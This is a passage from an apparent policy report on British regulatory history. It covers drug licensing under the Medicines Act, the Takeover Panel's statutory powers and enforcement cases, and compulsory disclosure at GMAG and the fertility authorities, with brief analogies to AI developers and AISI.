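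The people giving the advice and the way they worked changed rather little under the new law. The Committee on Safety of Medicines replaced the Committee on Safety of Drugs, with a similar set of sub-committees, and Dunlop moved up to chair the Medicines Commission. In July 1972 a health minister, Michael Alison, said in Hansard (1972) that every substantive application for a new product licence had gone to the expert committee and that, appeals aside, the authority had followed its advice. Kenneth Clarke, a later health minister, told MPs in Hansard (1983) that he was the first to go against the committee, by refusing a licence for the drug Depo-Provera. Ministers had held the legal power to decide since 1971, but for more than a decade they had in effect left the decisions to the experts.

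Medicines already on sale were treated much more leniently. About 36,000 products received a "licence of right", with no check on their safety, quality or efficacy. The government did not set up a committee to review them until 1975, in response to a European directive, and the work took until 1990, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. Doctors could keep using older products without further review, including Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test that some people suspected of causing birth defects. When the committee began making enquiries, companies voluntarily gave up some 10,000 licences, more than a quarter of the total, although many of those products may have been obsolete.

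Applications for new products fell when licensing began. By Joseph's figures, companies sent the voluntary Committee 554 applications in the first eight months of 1971, or about 69 a month. Its successor received 147 in the last four months, about 37 a month, and the rate was similar in early 1972. Some companies had probably hurried to apply under the old rules, since the rate for early 1971 was higher than in 1970. The drop did not last, and between 1976 and 1978 the successor committee received more than 600 applications a year.

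### Slower reviews

Hartley and Maynard, two economists at the University of York, made one of the first attempts to measure what the Act had cost. In 1980 they sent a questionnaire to 25 drug companies. The ABPI picked some of these companies and the researchers chose the rest at random. They received 16 replies, which covered 17 companies and almost three-quarters of the industry's British workforce. The ABPI had set up the study's publisher, the Office of Health Economics, and the companies that replied had an interest in lighter regulation. Hartley and Maynard acknowledged the risk of bias and checked some of the answers against company records. They also noted that they had not surveyed companies that had left the industry since the Act, which it might have hurt most.

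Eleven companies supplied dates for individual drugs, which are better evidence than the opinions. Hartley and Maynard sorted them into three groups, and the table gives the averages for each group.

| Drugs | Number in group | Review before trial | Review before marketing | From first synthesis to sale in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First made 1958–65, on sale by 1968–69 | 12 | 4.2 months | 3.4 months | 5 years 4 months |
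| First made before 1968, on sale in 1970 or later | 17 | 5.4 months | 8.2 months | 9 years 11 months |
| First made in 1968 or later, on sale in the 1970s | 14 | 6.2 months | 8.8 months | 6 years 10 months |

The combined time for both reviews rose from under 8 months to 15. The marketing review accounted for most of the increase. The early figure of 3.4 months is close to the *Spectator*'s "under three months". This part of the evidence seems fairly solid, though the samples are small.

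The apparent doubling of total development time is a much weaker finding. Hartley and Maynard sorted the drugs partly by when they reached the market, so a drug from the early 1960s fell into the first group if it was developed quickly and the second if it was developed slowly. That alone would make the second group look slow. Drugs from 1968 onwards took less than seven years on average, but that average covers only five drugs and leaves out any still in development in 1979. The second group is also not a clean measure of the Act's effect, because licensing began only in September 1971. A drug that went on sale in 1970 had been through Dunlop's committee instead.

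Using the companies' own estimates, Hartley and Maynard attributed about half of the increase, or some two years and four months per drug, to the Act. They attributed the rest to other influences, such as more complicated science. Even half is probably too high because of the way they grouped the drugs.

The companies ranked a shortage of qualified staff at the licensing authority as the main reason reviews took longer, followed by growing regulatory requirements. One company estimated that professional staff looked at its application on only about 20 of the days the authority had it. Official figures show that between 1975 and 1978, annual approvals for trials and marketing combined fell from 313 to 143, while the backlog grew from 200 applications to 475. Staff numbers rose by 31% over the same years, but the new staff also had to inspect factories and review thousands of old products.

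### What the delay cost, and the trials that went abroad

Hartley and Maynard cautiously estimated that the Act cost the community £25 million to £28 million a year at 1979 prices, and their best guess was £36 million. The industry's annual sales were then about £2 billion. Some of the cost is easy to believe, such as extra staff salaries, better quality control, and the regulator's own budget of around £5 million.

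Hartley and Maynard estimated that late launches cost the industry about £15 million a year in lost profits, based on what eight companies said they had lost on a typical product. Those losses totalled £21.65 million, of which one company reported £15 million. The median was only £0.5 million, and using it instead of the average would have reduced the annual estimate to about £3 million. Hartley and Maynard did not put a value on the injuries that the Act might have prevented, so their study cannot show whether the Act was worth the money, although they plainly had doubts.

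The evidence that research was moving abroad was clearer. In 1968 the typical British-owned company did all its research and development in Britain, and by 1979 it did only 80% there. Eight of the sixteen respondents named an increase in research abroad as a major effect of the Act. Much of the work that moved was early clinical testing, and the usual destinations were West Germany, Scandinavia and the United States. Companies complained that trial applications took months in Britain but 30 days or less in several other countries. Part of the difference in speed arose because some of those countries did not examine applications the way Britain did.

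This was more a change in where companies did their work than a retreat from Britain. No company had cut its research spending in real terms since 1968, and none of the foreign-owned ones had reduced the share of research they did in Britain. Most respondents said they would still choose to set up research there. The companies also sold the finished drugs in Britain, so the regulator still saw the evidence before marketing, but it had lost its early look at some of the trials.

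Within about ten years, ministers were able to relax one of the Act's most unpopular requirements, the trial certificate, without repealing the Act or giving up control over marketing. Twelve of the sixteen companies had asked for more flexibility, especially for reform of the certificate. Six wanted faster decisions, and one idea was to let a company go ahead if it had heard nothing within, say, three months. By January 1982, the authorities were exempting suitable trials from the certificate altogether. In his foreword to the study, written that month, George Teeling-Smith of the Office of Health Economics said the exemption scheme had substantially reduced the delays.

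### Whether companies still cooperated

Some companies felt relations had become stiffer. One complained that the legal framework gave "less opportunity for the informal resolution of problems", as Ayres and Braithwaite's critics would expect from a regulator with formal powers and appeals. All sixteen respondents called the Act too bureaucratic.

Yet much of the old bargaining survived. Most of the companies had at some point withdrawn an application, often because the regulator wanted more data, and some evidently preferred withdrawing to a formal refusal. Companies that had received refusals typically had 3% to 8% of their applications turned down, close to the 4% that Dunlop's committee had rejected. Refusals now had legal force, but they do not seem to have become much more common.

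### What the regulator learned, and what it kept to itself

The regulator received more paperwork under the Act, and the typical company said its applications had tripled in length since licensing began. By 1980 a typical application to test a new drug ran to 1,600 pages, and one to market it ran to 2,500. Each member of the Committee on Safety of Medicines received about 500 sheets before every meeting. It is hard to know how much of this was useful to the experts, and five of the companies said they would drop some tests if the Act did not require them.

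Reports of suspected side effects also increased. Dunlop's committee had invited doctors to submit them on reply-paid "yellow cards", and complained for years of gross under-reporting. It received 2,837 reports in 1971. Its successor received 4,818 in 1974 and 11,873 in 1978. The licensing powers cannot directly explain the rise, because reporting remained voluntary for doctors throughout. A redesigned card, which had already encouraged reporting in a pilot scheme, may have helped.

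The case of Opren, an arthritis drug from the American company Eli Lilly, showed the limits of the new system. Clarke gave MPs its history in January 1983. Lilly applied for a licence in 1977. The Committee on Safety of Medicines wanted to know more about side effects and put off its decision. By February 1980 it had evidence on 330 patients in Britain and 1,681 in North America, 39 of whom had taken the drug for more than two years. The authority granted a licence the following month, and Britain became the first country to approve Opren.

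Within about a year of Opren's launch, doctors had reported about 2,000 suspected reactions. Most concerned the skin and nails, as the trials had predicted, but nearly 200 concerned the stomach and gut, mainly in elderly patients. In June 1981 a researcher, Dr Hamdy, told a company seminar in Paris that the drug stayed in older people's bodies for much longer. Officials met Lilly in July, but there is no record that anyone mentioned this finding. The company raised the subject in August and handed over Hamdy's study, with two others, in October. In May 1982 a Belfast doctor published an account of five patients over 80 who had died of jaundice while taking Opren. Many more reports followed, and that summer the authority suspended the licence. By January 1983 there had been 3,827 reports, including 76 of deaths, according to Jack Ashley, the Labour MP who had called the debate.

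Clarke denied that there had been any avoidable delay. He said that the studies Lilly handed over conflicted, and that Hamdy had suggested older patients might manage on lower doses, not that the drug was dangerous. That is a fair defence of the October decision not to take drastic action. But the episode shows how heavily a regulator with full licensing powers still depended on the company. Lilly ran the trials and held the early research on elderly patients for several months before officials saw it. The warning that finally settled the matter came from a doctor with no connection to the licensing process.

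Ashley was just as angry about secrecy. He had asked the government whether the trials had included old people. A minister replied only that the company had supplied information about the drug and the elderly. When Ashley asked what that information showed, Clarke referred him back to the first reply. Clarke told the House that "the information that we get is the company's property", and warned that full disclosure would let foreign competitors steal British discoveries. He also thought newspapers would alarm people with results from animal tests.

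This secrecy predated the Act. Joseph told Parliament in 1972 that under the voluntary system the Committee had not normally disclosed even the names of the drugs that companies submitted. Licensing did give doctors new data sheets, which in Opren's case listed the known side effects. But the companies' evidence remained closed to the public, as it had been in Dunlop's time. The government had gained a legal right to see companies' data but had not used its new leverage to let anyone else see them.

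### Was the voluntary scheme better?

The *Spectator* columnist thought so, and wrote that Dunlop's committee had not made "a single important boob". By the time Hartley and Maynard's study came out, returning to a voluntary scheme had become respectable enough for them to discuss. The idea has some merit, because Dunlop's committee was quick and cheap, and nearly every company seems to have submitted its drugs.

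Part of the contrast is unfair to the Act, however. The column appeared in November 1970, ten months before licensing began, so it compared a working committee with a forecast of its replacement. The forecast of more delay proved correct, but a voluntary committee would also have faced the harder science of the 1970s and would have slowed down without more staff. The Committee's clean record also covered less than eight years and only new drugs. Harm from a product from the 1950s did not count against the Committee, because reviewing such products was not its job.

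Hartley and Maynard asked all sixteen companies whether Parliament should keep the Act, change it or abolish it. All of them wanted it changed rather than abolished, which surprised the researchers after so many complaints. The researchers suggested that companies considered abolition unrealistic while other countries kept their own rules. The replies contain another possible reason, since several respondents said the Act had protected patients from companies with poor testing facilities, or had forced less reputable companies to meet a minimum standard. A company that already met the standard had little to fear from a law that made its rivals meet it too, even if it disliked the forms.

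Judging from the cases that came to light, Linstead and Grosset seem to have been too pessimistic about cooperation in 1963, but they were right about the gaps. Eight years of voluntary review did nothing about unlicensed factories or the thousands of medicines already in use, and work on those older medicines under the Act began very slowly.

Robinson had attacked the voluntary scheme in opposition but changed his mind about its value in office. He told MPs in 1968 that if he had been able to introduce the Medicines Bill four years earlier, without the Committee's experience to draw on, "it would have been a less good Bill".

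## How did the Takeover Panel gain legal powers and keep its informal methods?

The Takeover Panel, which oversees bids for British public companies, worked without a statute for 38 years, until Parliament gave it one in 2006. This was a less drastic change than the drug reviewers' move to licensing. The Panel kept its name, its rulebook and its practice of settling questions by conversation. It also gained legal powers, some of which it has hardly used.

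In a takeover, a bidder offers to buy a company's shares from its shareholders. The Panel makes sure that the bidder and the company's directors treat shareholders fairly and let them choose, but it doesn't decide whether the deal is a good one. Under Rule 9 of its rulebook, the City Code on Takeovers and Mergers, anyone who builds up 30% or more of the votes, alone or with allies, must normally offer to buy all the remaining shares. The offer must include cash, at no less than the highest price the buyers paid in the previous 12 months. Without this rule, a buyer could pay a few large investors well for control and offer the other shareholders nothing.

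### Rulings by consultation

In the 1950s, directors who disliked a bid often blocked it without asking their shareholders. According to Mukwiri's *The Myth of Tactical Litigation in UK Takeovers*, the Governor of the Bank of England introduced guidance in 1959 and tightened it in 1963, but this did not protect shareholders well enough, and the Panel began work in March 1968.

A staff team called the Executive does the daily work. Bidders, target companies and their advisers consult it before they act, and it rules on what the Code requires while the bid is under way. Sagayam (2017) reports in *Learnings from Some Recent Contested Cases Before the UK Takeover Panel* that it makes hundreds of rulings each year. Anyone who disagrees with a ruling can ask the Panel's Hearings Committee to review it and then appeal to an independent board, but few do.

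The Executive expects people to follow the spirit of the Code as well as its wording, and it can improvise. In 2000, when rival offers for the utility company Hyder were driving speculation in its shares, the Panel told the bidders to submit sealed bids, although no rule provided for this.

Many of the Executive's staff come from the firms it regulates, some of them on secondment. In March 2026 the Takeover Panel (2026) appointed Citigroup's head of UK mergers and acquisitions as a deputy director general. A banker who misleads the Panel may therefore be talking to a former colleague, and will probably need a ruling from the Executive again soon.

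Until 2006, the only sanction the Panel could impose itself was censure. Harsher penalties had to come from the Stock Exchange, trade associations or government departments. The law professor Paul Davies points out in the University of Oxford's *Enforcing the Takeover Panel's Decisions* (2018) that these penalties did not always suit the breach and did not follow automatically from a Panel decision.

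The Panel's most severe penalty is "cold-shouldering". The Panel declares that a person is unlikely to comply with the Code, and firms regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) may then not act for that person on a transaction the Code covers, as the FCA's *Statement on Takeover Panel cold-shouldering of David Cunningham King* explains. This amounts to a market ban for someone who makes a living from takeovers, but it has very little effect on someone who makes a single purchase with their own money.

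Before 2006, the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, already required the firms it authorised to give the Panel information and assistance, according to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006). The Panel relied on voluntary cooperation only from people outside financial regulation. This was closer to co-regulation than to self-regulation, as the City called it, because another body held the power to compel cooperation.

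### The Datafin judgment

The Panel had no statutory basis, but courts could still review its decisions. Datafin, a company unhappy with one of those decisions, sought judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. The Panel argued that courts could review only bodies whose power came from legislation or the royal prerogative. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in a judgment reported in 1987.

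The same judgment gave bidders little reason to use their new right. Sir John Donaldson, the senior judge, expected the relationship between court and Panel to be "historic rather than contemporaneous". Even a wrong Panel decision would stand until a court set it aside. In most cases the judges would let the bid run its course, consider the complaint afterwards and issue a declaration so that the Panel did not repeat its mistake. Donaldson reasoned that bids move quickly and that thousands of investors trade shares on the assumption that the Panel's rulings are valid.

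The Court of Appeal followed this approach when the brewer Guinness challenged the Panel. The judges called the Panel's conduct "insensitive and unwise" but let its decision stand. A bidder could therefore persuade a court that the Panel had behaved badly without gaining anything in the takeover.

### Seventeen years of resistance

The pressure for a statute came from Brussels, not from a scandal like thalidomide. The European Commission wanted common takeover rules across the member states, and a directive would oblige Britain to put its own rules into law. The Panel was arguing against the idea as early as its annual report for 1987. It predicted that rules set in law would either have to be weaker or would apply even where they produced harsh results, because officials could no longer waive them.

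The City was more afraid of tactical litigation, meaning lawsuits brought to obstruct a bid or a defence against one. If the target of a hostile takeover can keep the bidder in court for months, the bidder's financing may fall through or its shareholders may lose patience. Parties to American takeovers often fight in court, and the Panel did not want the same in London.

The Commission based its 1989 draft largely on the City Code, but the draft did not gain the Panel's support. A House of Lords committee recommended rejecting the next draft, published in 1996. In 1999 the Panel still maintained that only "having no Directive at all" would eliminate the risk of more litigation. It softened its tone the following year, once the draft contained what it called damage-limitation provisions. Member states adopted the Takeovers Directive in 2004 with a clause that left national courts free to refuse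 to hear cases during a bid.

Mukwiri argues that there was never much evidence to support the fear of tactical litigation. A Cambridge study covering five years had found that such litigation was very rare in Britain. But the study examined the old system, so it could not show what would happen under a new one. The Panel's long resistance may also have helped to keep litigation rare, because it gave British negotiators time and a reason to get the protective clauses into the text.

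Parliament had not finished the Companies Bill by the Directive's deadline of 20 May 2006, so ministers made temporary regulations. These mostly covered bids for companies on the main regulated markets and left out AIM, London's junior market. For almost eleven months the Panel applied the same Code with the force of law to some companies and without it to others.

### What Part 28 changed

Part 28 of the *Companies Act 2006* replaced the temporary regulations in April 2007. The table compares the Panel's position before and after the change.

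| | Before May 2006 | Under Part 28 |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | A City rulebook without statutory force | Statutory rules, which the Panel makes itself |
| Rulings | Effective through custom and other bodies' sanctions | Legally binding, subject to review and appeal |
| Information | A duty on regulated financial firms, voluntary help from others | The Panel may demand documents and information from anyone |
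| Panel's own remedies | Censure | Censure, directions, and compensation orders for some breaches |
| Court enforcement | No statutory route | Available, but only to the Panel |

Parliament required the Panel to make its own takeover rules in line with the Directive's general principles, and allowed it to carry over what was already in the old Code. The Panel may also waive or modify a rule in a particular case, provided it gives reasons. This power addressed the Panel's 1987 prediction that legislation would make the rules rigid. The Panel has no approval power like the one in the Medicines Act, so a bidder needs no licence, and the Panel still takes no view on whether the bid should succeed.

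Under section 947, the Panel can send anyone a written notice requiring specified documents or information by a reasonable deadline. It may ask only for what it reasonably needs for its work, and people can withhold confidential legal advice. An official who improperly discloses what a business has handed over commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, which gives companies some assurance that they can answer frankly.

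Under the policy in the Takeover Panel's *Requiring Information and Documents* (2020), the Executive may start with an ordinary request and a deadline for the reply, and does not usually issue a notice until that deadline has passed. It can issue a notice immediately if the matter is urgent, or if it suspects that someone might destroy documents or move them abroad.

The Code requires anyone dealing with the Panel to volunteer any relevant information they have and to correct it if it changes, so the Panel does not always have to know what to ask for. When the Panel consulted on the wording, some respondents wanted to limit the duty to correct information to "material" errors and changes. The Takeover Panel's *The Implementation of the Takeovers Directive* (2006) records that the Panel refused, because it had to see all the relevant facts and judge for itself which were material. Because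 the Code now has statutory force, the Panel can ask a court to enforce this duty too.

Several sections of the Act remove a party's reasons for suing. A bidder cannot ask a court to stop a rival from breaking the Code, because only the Panel may apply for such an order. Nor can the bidder claim damages for breach of statutory duty. A completed deal remains valid even if someone broke the rules. The Panel and its staff are immune from claims for damages unless they acted in bad faith. Judicial review is still available, but the official summary of the *Companies Act 2006* refers to Datafin and the court's preference for waiting until a bid is over.

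### How often the Panel has used its powers

At first, little seemed to change. In June 2006, two weeks after the temporary regulations took effect, the Panel told a consortium led by Goldman Sachs to say clearly whether it would bid for the airport operator BAA, and the consortium complied. In March 2007 it gave a group of private equity firms five weeks to make an offer for the supermarket chain Sainsbury's or withdraw, and they withdrew. The trade magazine Private Funds CFO reported that some observers thought the Panel was more powerful than at any time in its 39-year history.

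The Panel then made little use of its new powers. It did not ask a court to enforce a ruling until April 2017, nearly eleven years after it first could, and by the end of 2024 it had done so in only two cases. It made its first compensation order in December 2023. Cold-shouldering is also rare, and a 2024 case was only the fifth, according to BCLP's *Takeover Panel sanctions*. The number of section 947 notices the Panel issues does not appear to be public, though it would be the best guide to how much the information power matters.

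Disputes within the Panel's own system are also rare. The Hearings Committee did not meet in 2024–25, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Takeover Panel Hearings Committee chair rejects appeal against Panel Executive ruling*.

The feared wave of lawsuits does not seem to have arrived. In 2017 Sagayam described British takeovers as generally free of tactical litigation, though she noted a recent run of contested rulings. A year later Davies knew of no evidence that the courts had become readier to interfere. These are informed judgments, but nobody seems to have published a count of cases before and after 2006, and Sagayam's firm acted for the Panel in court in 2024. Still, a bidder that had stalled a big takeover through the courts would have made headlines, and lawyers would have copied the tactic. Such lawsuits were already rare before 2006, so the Act's protections probably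 kept them rare rather than making them rare.

### Dave King and Rangers

The case that first took the Panel to court concerned Rangers, a Glasgow football club. Dave King, a long-standing supporter and businessman living in South Africa, wanted to replace the club's board. On 31 December 2014 three allied investors bought about 16% of the company that owned the club. On the same day, King ordered the purchase of nearly 15% more through a British Virgin Islands company owned by a family trust. With earlier holdings, the group had 34.05%.

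King knew about the 30% rule. One of the allies, George Letham, had emailed him that day to remind him that they would have to make an offer for the whole company if they went over the limit. The Takeover Panel's *Ruling of the Hearings Committee* (2019) records that when an official telephoned nine days later, King denied having discussed the purchases with Letham beforehand. He later said that he had deleted his emails and could not recover them. The Executive obtained them from his broker, Cantor Fitzgerald, and the committee thought it might well have been impossible to prove the case without them. London brokers had to assist the Panel under the financial regulator's rules even before 2006, so section 947 may have made little difference to the outcome.

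The Executive ruled in June 2016 that King must make an offer at 20p a share. He used both stages of appeal, lost the second in March 2017 and ignored the result. On 13 April, the day after his deadline passed, the Panel applied to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, according to the law firm Thrings (2017). *Goldilocks (Control) and the Three Bears*, an academic study of the case, notes that some had doubted the Panel would ever go to court, because doing so would let a judge scrutinise its decisions.

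King told the court that he had no money of his own to make an offer and no control over the trust's money. A judge ordered him to make the offer in December 2017, and the appeal judges upheld the order the following February. They saw their task as enforcing the Panel's ruling rather than hearing the case again. They confirmed that a court could refuse to enforce a Panel ruling, which the Panel had disputed, but they expected refusals to be rare. They also allowed the Panel to look behind the offshore companies to see who controlled the money.

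King announced an offer in March 2018, but no bank or similar firm confirmed that the cash was available. The Panel began proceedings for contempt of court in April. At the hearing in November, King promised the judge that he would ensure an offer that met the Code's requirements. The offer appeared on 25 January 2019, just over four years after the share purchases.

The offer lapsed because too few shareholders accepted it. The group ended up with 47.12%, short of the 50% it needed, so King did not have to buy any of the shares. In October 2019 the Panel cold-shouldered him for four years. King responded that the ruling did not affect his personal or business activities.

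Liptrap and Christie (2019), in *Disciplining Outsiders in UK Takeover Transactions*, call this a Pyrrhic victory for the Panel. They estimate that King spent about £1 million on the litigation, while a successful offer would have cost him £11 million, so holding out might have been rational if he expected delay to put shareholders off. It's hard to be sure that delay was what put them off. By the time of the appeals, Rangers shares had been trading privately at about 27.5p, and few people would sell at 20p when they could get more elsewhere. In December 2014, however, at least one large investor had agreed to sell at 20p, so more shareholders might have accepted a prompt offer.

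Liptrap and Christie suggest that the Panel should have threatened to make King and his allies sell down their holdings, and frozen their votes in the meantime. King had bought the shares to control the club's board, so this would have hurt him more than losing access to City banks.

### A case closer to home

King was an outsider, but senior executives of MWB, a London property group, caused the Panel at least as much trouble. In 2010 MWB's chief executive and two other senior figures used sham transactions through offshore companies to secretly take control of more than half the shares without making an offer. An investor complained in December 2011. The Executive did not start disciplinary proceedings until December 2022, although it had the power to require information throughout.

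The Takeover Panel's *Executive Statement on MWB Group Holdings plc* (July 2024) announced that ten people would be cold-shouldered for one to five years. All ten, including two lawyers at a Swiss firm and the chairman of a French advisory company, had broken the duty not to mislead the Panel. The legal power to demand information had not stopped the ten from giving false or incomplete answers, and years of investigation followed.

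The Panel also ordered the three executives to compensate former shareholders. Briggs (2024), the High Court judge who heard this second enforcement case, ordered them to pay £44.8 million, including the costs of running the compensation scheme. Two of the three were already bankrupt, and the third said he could not pay. Briggs declined to follow the Scottish judges in describing refusals as "rare" and preferred to weigh the circumstances each time, which leaves the Panel slightly less certain of enforcement in future cases.

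### Why the change went smoothly

The Panel deals most often with people who work on one bid after another. An investment bank that fought it over one bid would face the same officials in the next, and Liptrap and Christie add that the City has a financial interest in keeping the system as it is. These incentives remained after 2006, so the new powers gave most firms no reason to behave differently.

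These firms also pass the Panel's influence on to their clients. The Code makes financial advisers responsible for ensuring, as far as they reasonably can, that the companies they advise know the rules and follow them. Even a foreign bidder who has never heard of the Panel will usually hire a London bank that is familiar with it. King's case shows what can happen without such advisers. The Hearings Committee found that he had persistently resisted appointing experienced advisers until his promises to the court forced him to.

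The statute also contained few surprises for the industry. Companies and advisers had worked under the Code for decades, and the Directive borrowed many of its rules. When the Panel consulted on the change, it received only nine responses, all supporting the general approach. The objections were about details, such as whether employers would have to train all their staff in the Code. The Panel accepted that training everyone would be unreasonable and asked only for timely guidance to those who needed it.

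In the same consultation, some respondents wanted the Panel to cover more companies that traded on London's junior markets but were based abroad. The Panel declined because it might be unable to enforce the Code against their directors, which would leave shareholders with only a "false promise of protection". The Panel's good record therefore partly reflects its choice of whom to regulate.

Frontier AI developers resemble the City's repeat players in that each will soon have another model to test, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with AISI. But a developer can release a model without hiring a British bank or broker, so AISI has no equivalent of the adviser who warns a client about the rules or the broker who hands over the emails.

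## Do regulators learn more once disclosure is compulsory?

Ten people in the MWB case gave the Takeover Panel false or incomplete answers, even though it had the power to demand information. Two science regulators are a better test of what compulsion adds, because new laws changed both what they could find out and what people could pass on. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) began reviewing genetic engineering experiments in 1976, two years before laboratories had to notify it. In 1991 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) replaced a voluntary body that had licensed fertility clinics. In both fields, officials learned more about who was doing what once disclosure was compulsory. But the fertility law also made it a crime for doctors to pass on much of what they knew, even in a medical emergency, and Parliament had to amend it within a year.

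### How GMAG graded an experiment

In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert genetic material from one organism into another where it could not occur naturally, but nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. In 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists called for some of the work to stop, including experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to drugs or combine them with DNA from cancer-causing viruses. Britain's Medical Research Council told its staff to comply. In *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*, Taylor calls this caution unusual in the history of workplace safety, where progress has mostly followed disasters. Taylor worked for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

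In 1975, a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the halt with graded precautions for most experiments. These included physical containment, which keeps the organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment, which uses bacteria or viruses that cannot survive outside it. A British working party then wrote a code of practice based on these precautions and recommended that the law require laboratories to notify HSE of their work.

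When the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) started, laboratories had general duties under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 but no specific duty to tell anyone about a genetic experiment. The education secretary, Shirley Williams, told Parliament that GMAG would examine proposals from laboratories, assess the hazards and advise on precautions (Hansard, 1976). She added that the government would consider regulations on which proposals laboratories had to submit.

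Under GMAG's guidance, a laboratory graded an experiment by the host organism together with the "vector" that carried DNA into it, the nature of the modified organism, and the substance it would produce. The grading put the work into one of four hazard groups, which determined how much containment the laboratory needed. A reviewer could check the grading only by knowing what the scientists planned to insert and what they hoped to make, and for a company, those were also the details a competitor would most like to have.

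### Commercial secrets and the union members

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, nominated some of GMAG's members, so a company that submitted a proposal was showing its plans to people outside both science and business. The main worry was patents. Whale (1977), in *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*, argued that premature disclosure under the laws then being discussed in the United States would essentially eliminate the chance of a patent. British companies had similar reasons to be careful.

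On 16 December 1977 GMAG adopted a special procedure for a six-month trial. If the company or scientist behind a proposal considered it particularly sensitive, and the chairman agreed, the proposal would go only to members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a declaration of confidentiality. The full group would still consider most proposals. The TUC's nominees abstained, and by late January they had not signed the declaration.

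The MP Arthur Lewis asked by what authority the chairman had "banned" the union members. Williams's reply in Hansard (1978) suggests that "banned" was an exaggeration, since any member without a conflict of interest could see the papers by signing. But union members who signed might be unable to warn the unions that had nominated them if a sensitive proposal revealed a risk to laboratory workers.

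Williams did not say whether any company had withheld a proposal, or a detail of one, before the procedure existed, so it is hard to tell whether GMAG was recovering information it had lost or trying to prevent a loss it feared. Either way, companies had a good bargaining position, because no regulation required them to send GMAG anything until August 1978.

### What the 1978 regulations added

From 1 August 1978, laboratories had to notify both GMAG and HSE of proposed genetic manipulation. HSE's inspectors could then visit a laboratory and use GMAG's guidance to judge whether it was meeting its general duties under the 1974 Act. GMAG remained an advisory group, but its advice now informed inspections by a regulator that could prosecute.

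A month earlier Hoechst UK (1978), the British arm of a German chemical company, had complained in a letter to Berg that many people in Britain thought the "present regulations" were hindering research and discouraging industrial investment. Since the legal duty had not yet begun, the complaint was at least partly about the voluntary system. The letter gave no example of a project that the company had delayed or moved abroad.

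The new duty covered making a modified organism but not later using it in a factory or releasing it into the environment. Leo Abse, an MP, asked about this gap before the regulations took effect, and a minister replied that the 1974 Act already provided protection (Hansard, 1978). HSE later filled the gap with voluntary arrangements under which companies notified it of large-scale industrial use and planned releases. For part of the 1980s, HSE therefore received both compulsory and voluntary reports.

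Taylor describes the voluntary arrangements as successful, but was secretary to the committee that advised HSE on the notifications, so this is not an outside opinion. Taylor says the arrangements were replaced in 1989 because the definition of genetic manipulation was out of date, the 1978 regulations had become technically defective, and HSE did not want to wait for European rules due in 1991 or 1992. Public confidence was also a factor. Taylor does not list companies hiding information among the reasons.

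The 1989 regulations required 90 days' notice before a release, but they reduced reporting for low-risk industrial production. Under the voluntary scheme, companies had notified HSE of all large-scale use in advance. Under the new rules, a company that had registered its site and assessed the risks could report low-risk production once a year, after the event. HSE made this change to reduce paperwork, because a decade of experience had made it more confident. A regulator that moves from voluntary to compulsory reporting has to decide exactly what it needs, and it may decide that it needs less than companies were already reporting.

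### Why the work moved to HSE

GMAG did not last long after the law changed. In Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*, Peter Brooke, an education minister, explained the decision to abolish it. Experts increasingly agreed that the physical hazards were real but smaller than people had feared, and companies were starting to use the techniques in large-scale industrial processes. GMAG advised the education secretary and relied on the Medical Research Council for its staff, which suited a technology confined to research laboratories. Brooke did not mention the quarrel over commercial secrets. In 1984 a new Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation took over, under the Health and Safety Commission, with members representing employers and workers as well as scientific and medical experts.

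HSE was bound by a secrecy rule of its own. An MP's question in Hansard (1984) described section 28 of the 1974 Act as making it a crime for HSE staff to disclose information about hazardous substances without the consent of whoever had supplied it. Such secrecy was normal in the 1980s. *Risks, rights and secrets* (1989), a study of public access to information on hazardous industrial sites, calls confidentiality a traditional part of Britain's "consensual" approach to regulating risk. Companies gave inspectors information on the understanding that the public would not hear it.

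New regulations in 1992 took genetic notifications out of section 28. Under the part headed *Disclosure of Information Notified and Publicity*, a company that wants information kept confidential because disclosure might harm its competitive position must fully justify the claim. HSE consults the company and then decides. According to its *GMOs and the law*, HSE now keeps a public register of the premises and of certain projects. Medicines regulators, by contrast, were still treating companies' data as the companies' property in 1983, more than eleven years after licensing began.

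### Fertility clinics before the Act

The first scheme for overseeing fertility treatment was closer to AISI's position, because the voluntary body went to see the work for itself. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985 to oversee research on human embryos and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body. They had a strong reason to show that the field could govern itself. Progress Educational Trust's *How did we get here* reports that Enoch Powell, an MP, was promoting a bill to outlaw all embryo research.

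Centres attached their specific research proposals to their licence applications. According to AIM25, a catalogue of London archives, members of the Authority normally visited a centre before deciding. Centres could lawfully treat patients without a licence, so refusal or withdrawal hurt only their reputation.

The best-known dispute concerned the Wellington Hospital in London, which had the world's largest IVF clinic. Putting more embryos into a patient raises the chance of pregnancy, but also of triplets or more. The guidelines allowed no more than four eggs or embryos. Ian Craft, an IVF pioneer at the clinic, argued vehemently against such limits, and in 1987 the clinic briefly lost its licence because he had exceeded them. *Craft, Ian Logan*, an obituary by Craig (2019), gives this account and attributes the guidelines to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. That body did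 not yet exist, so the Voluntary Licensing Authority must have made the decision.

Three years later ministers still knew little about the results of fertility treatment. In October 1990 Dafydd Wigley, an MP, asked how many clinics offered particular treatments and how many pregnancies with twins, triplets or more had followed GIFT, in which doctors place eggs and sperm in the fallopian tube. Virginia Bottomley, a health minister, replied in Hansard (1990) that the government did not hold the information centrally. Some of it appeared in the annual report of the voluntary body, by then called the Interim Licensing Authority. The following May Wigley asked again about the number of clinics and got much the same answer.

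The voluntary scheme produced useful national figures. In its first annual report, published in 1992, the HFEA reported that IVF had produced 1,443 babies in 1990, a success rate of 12.5%. Reporting became compulsory the year after the 1990 treatments, so clinics must have supplied those results without a legal duty.

### The compulsory register

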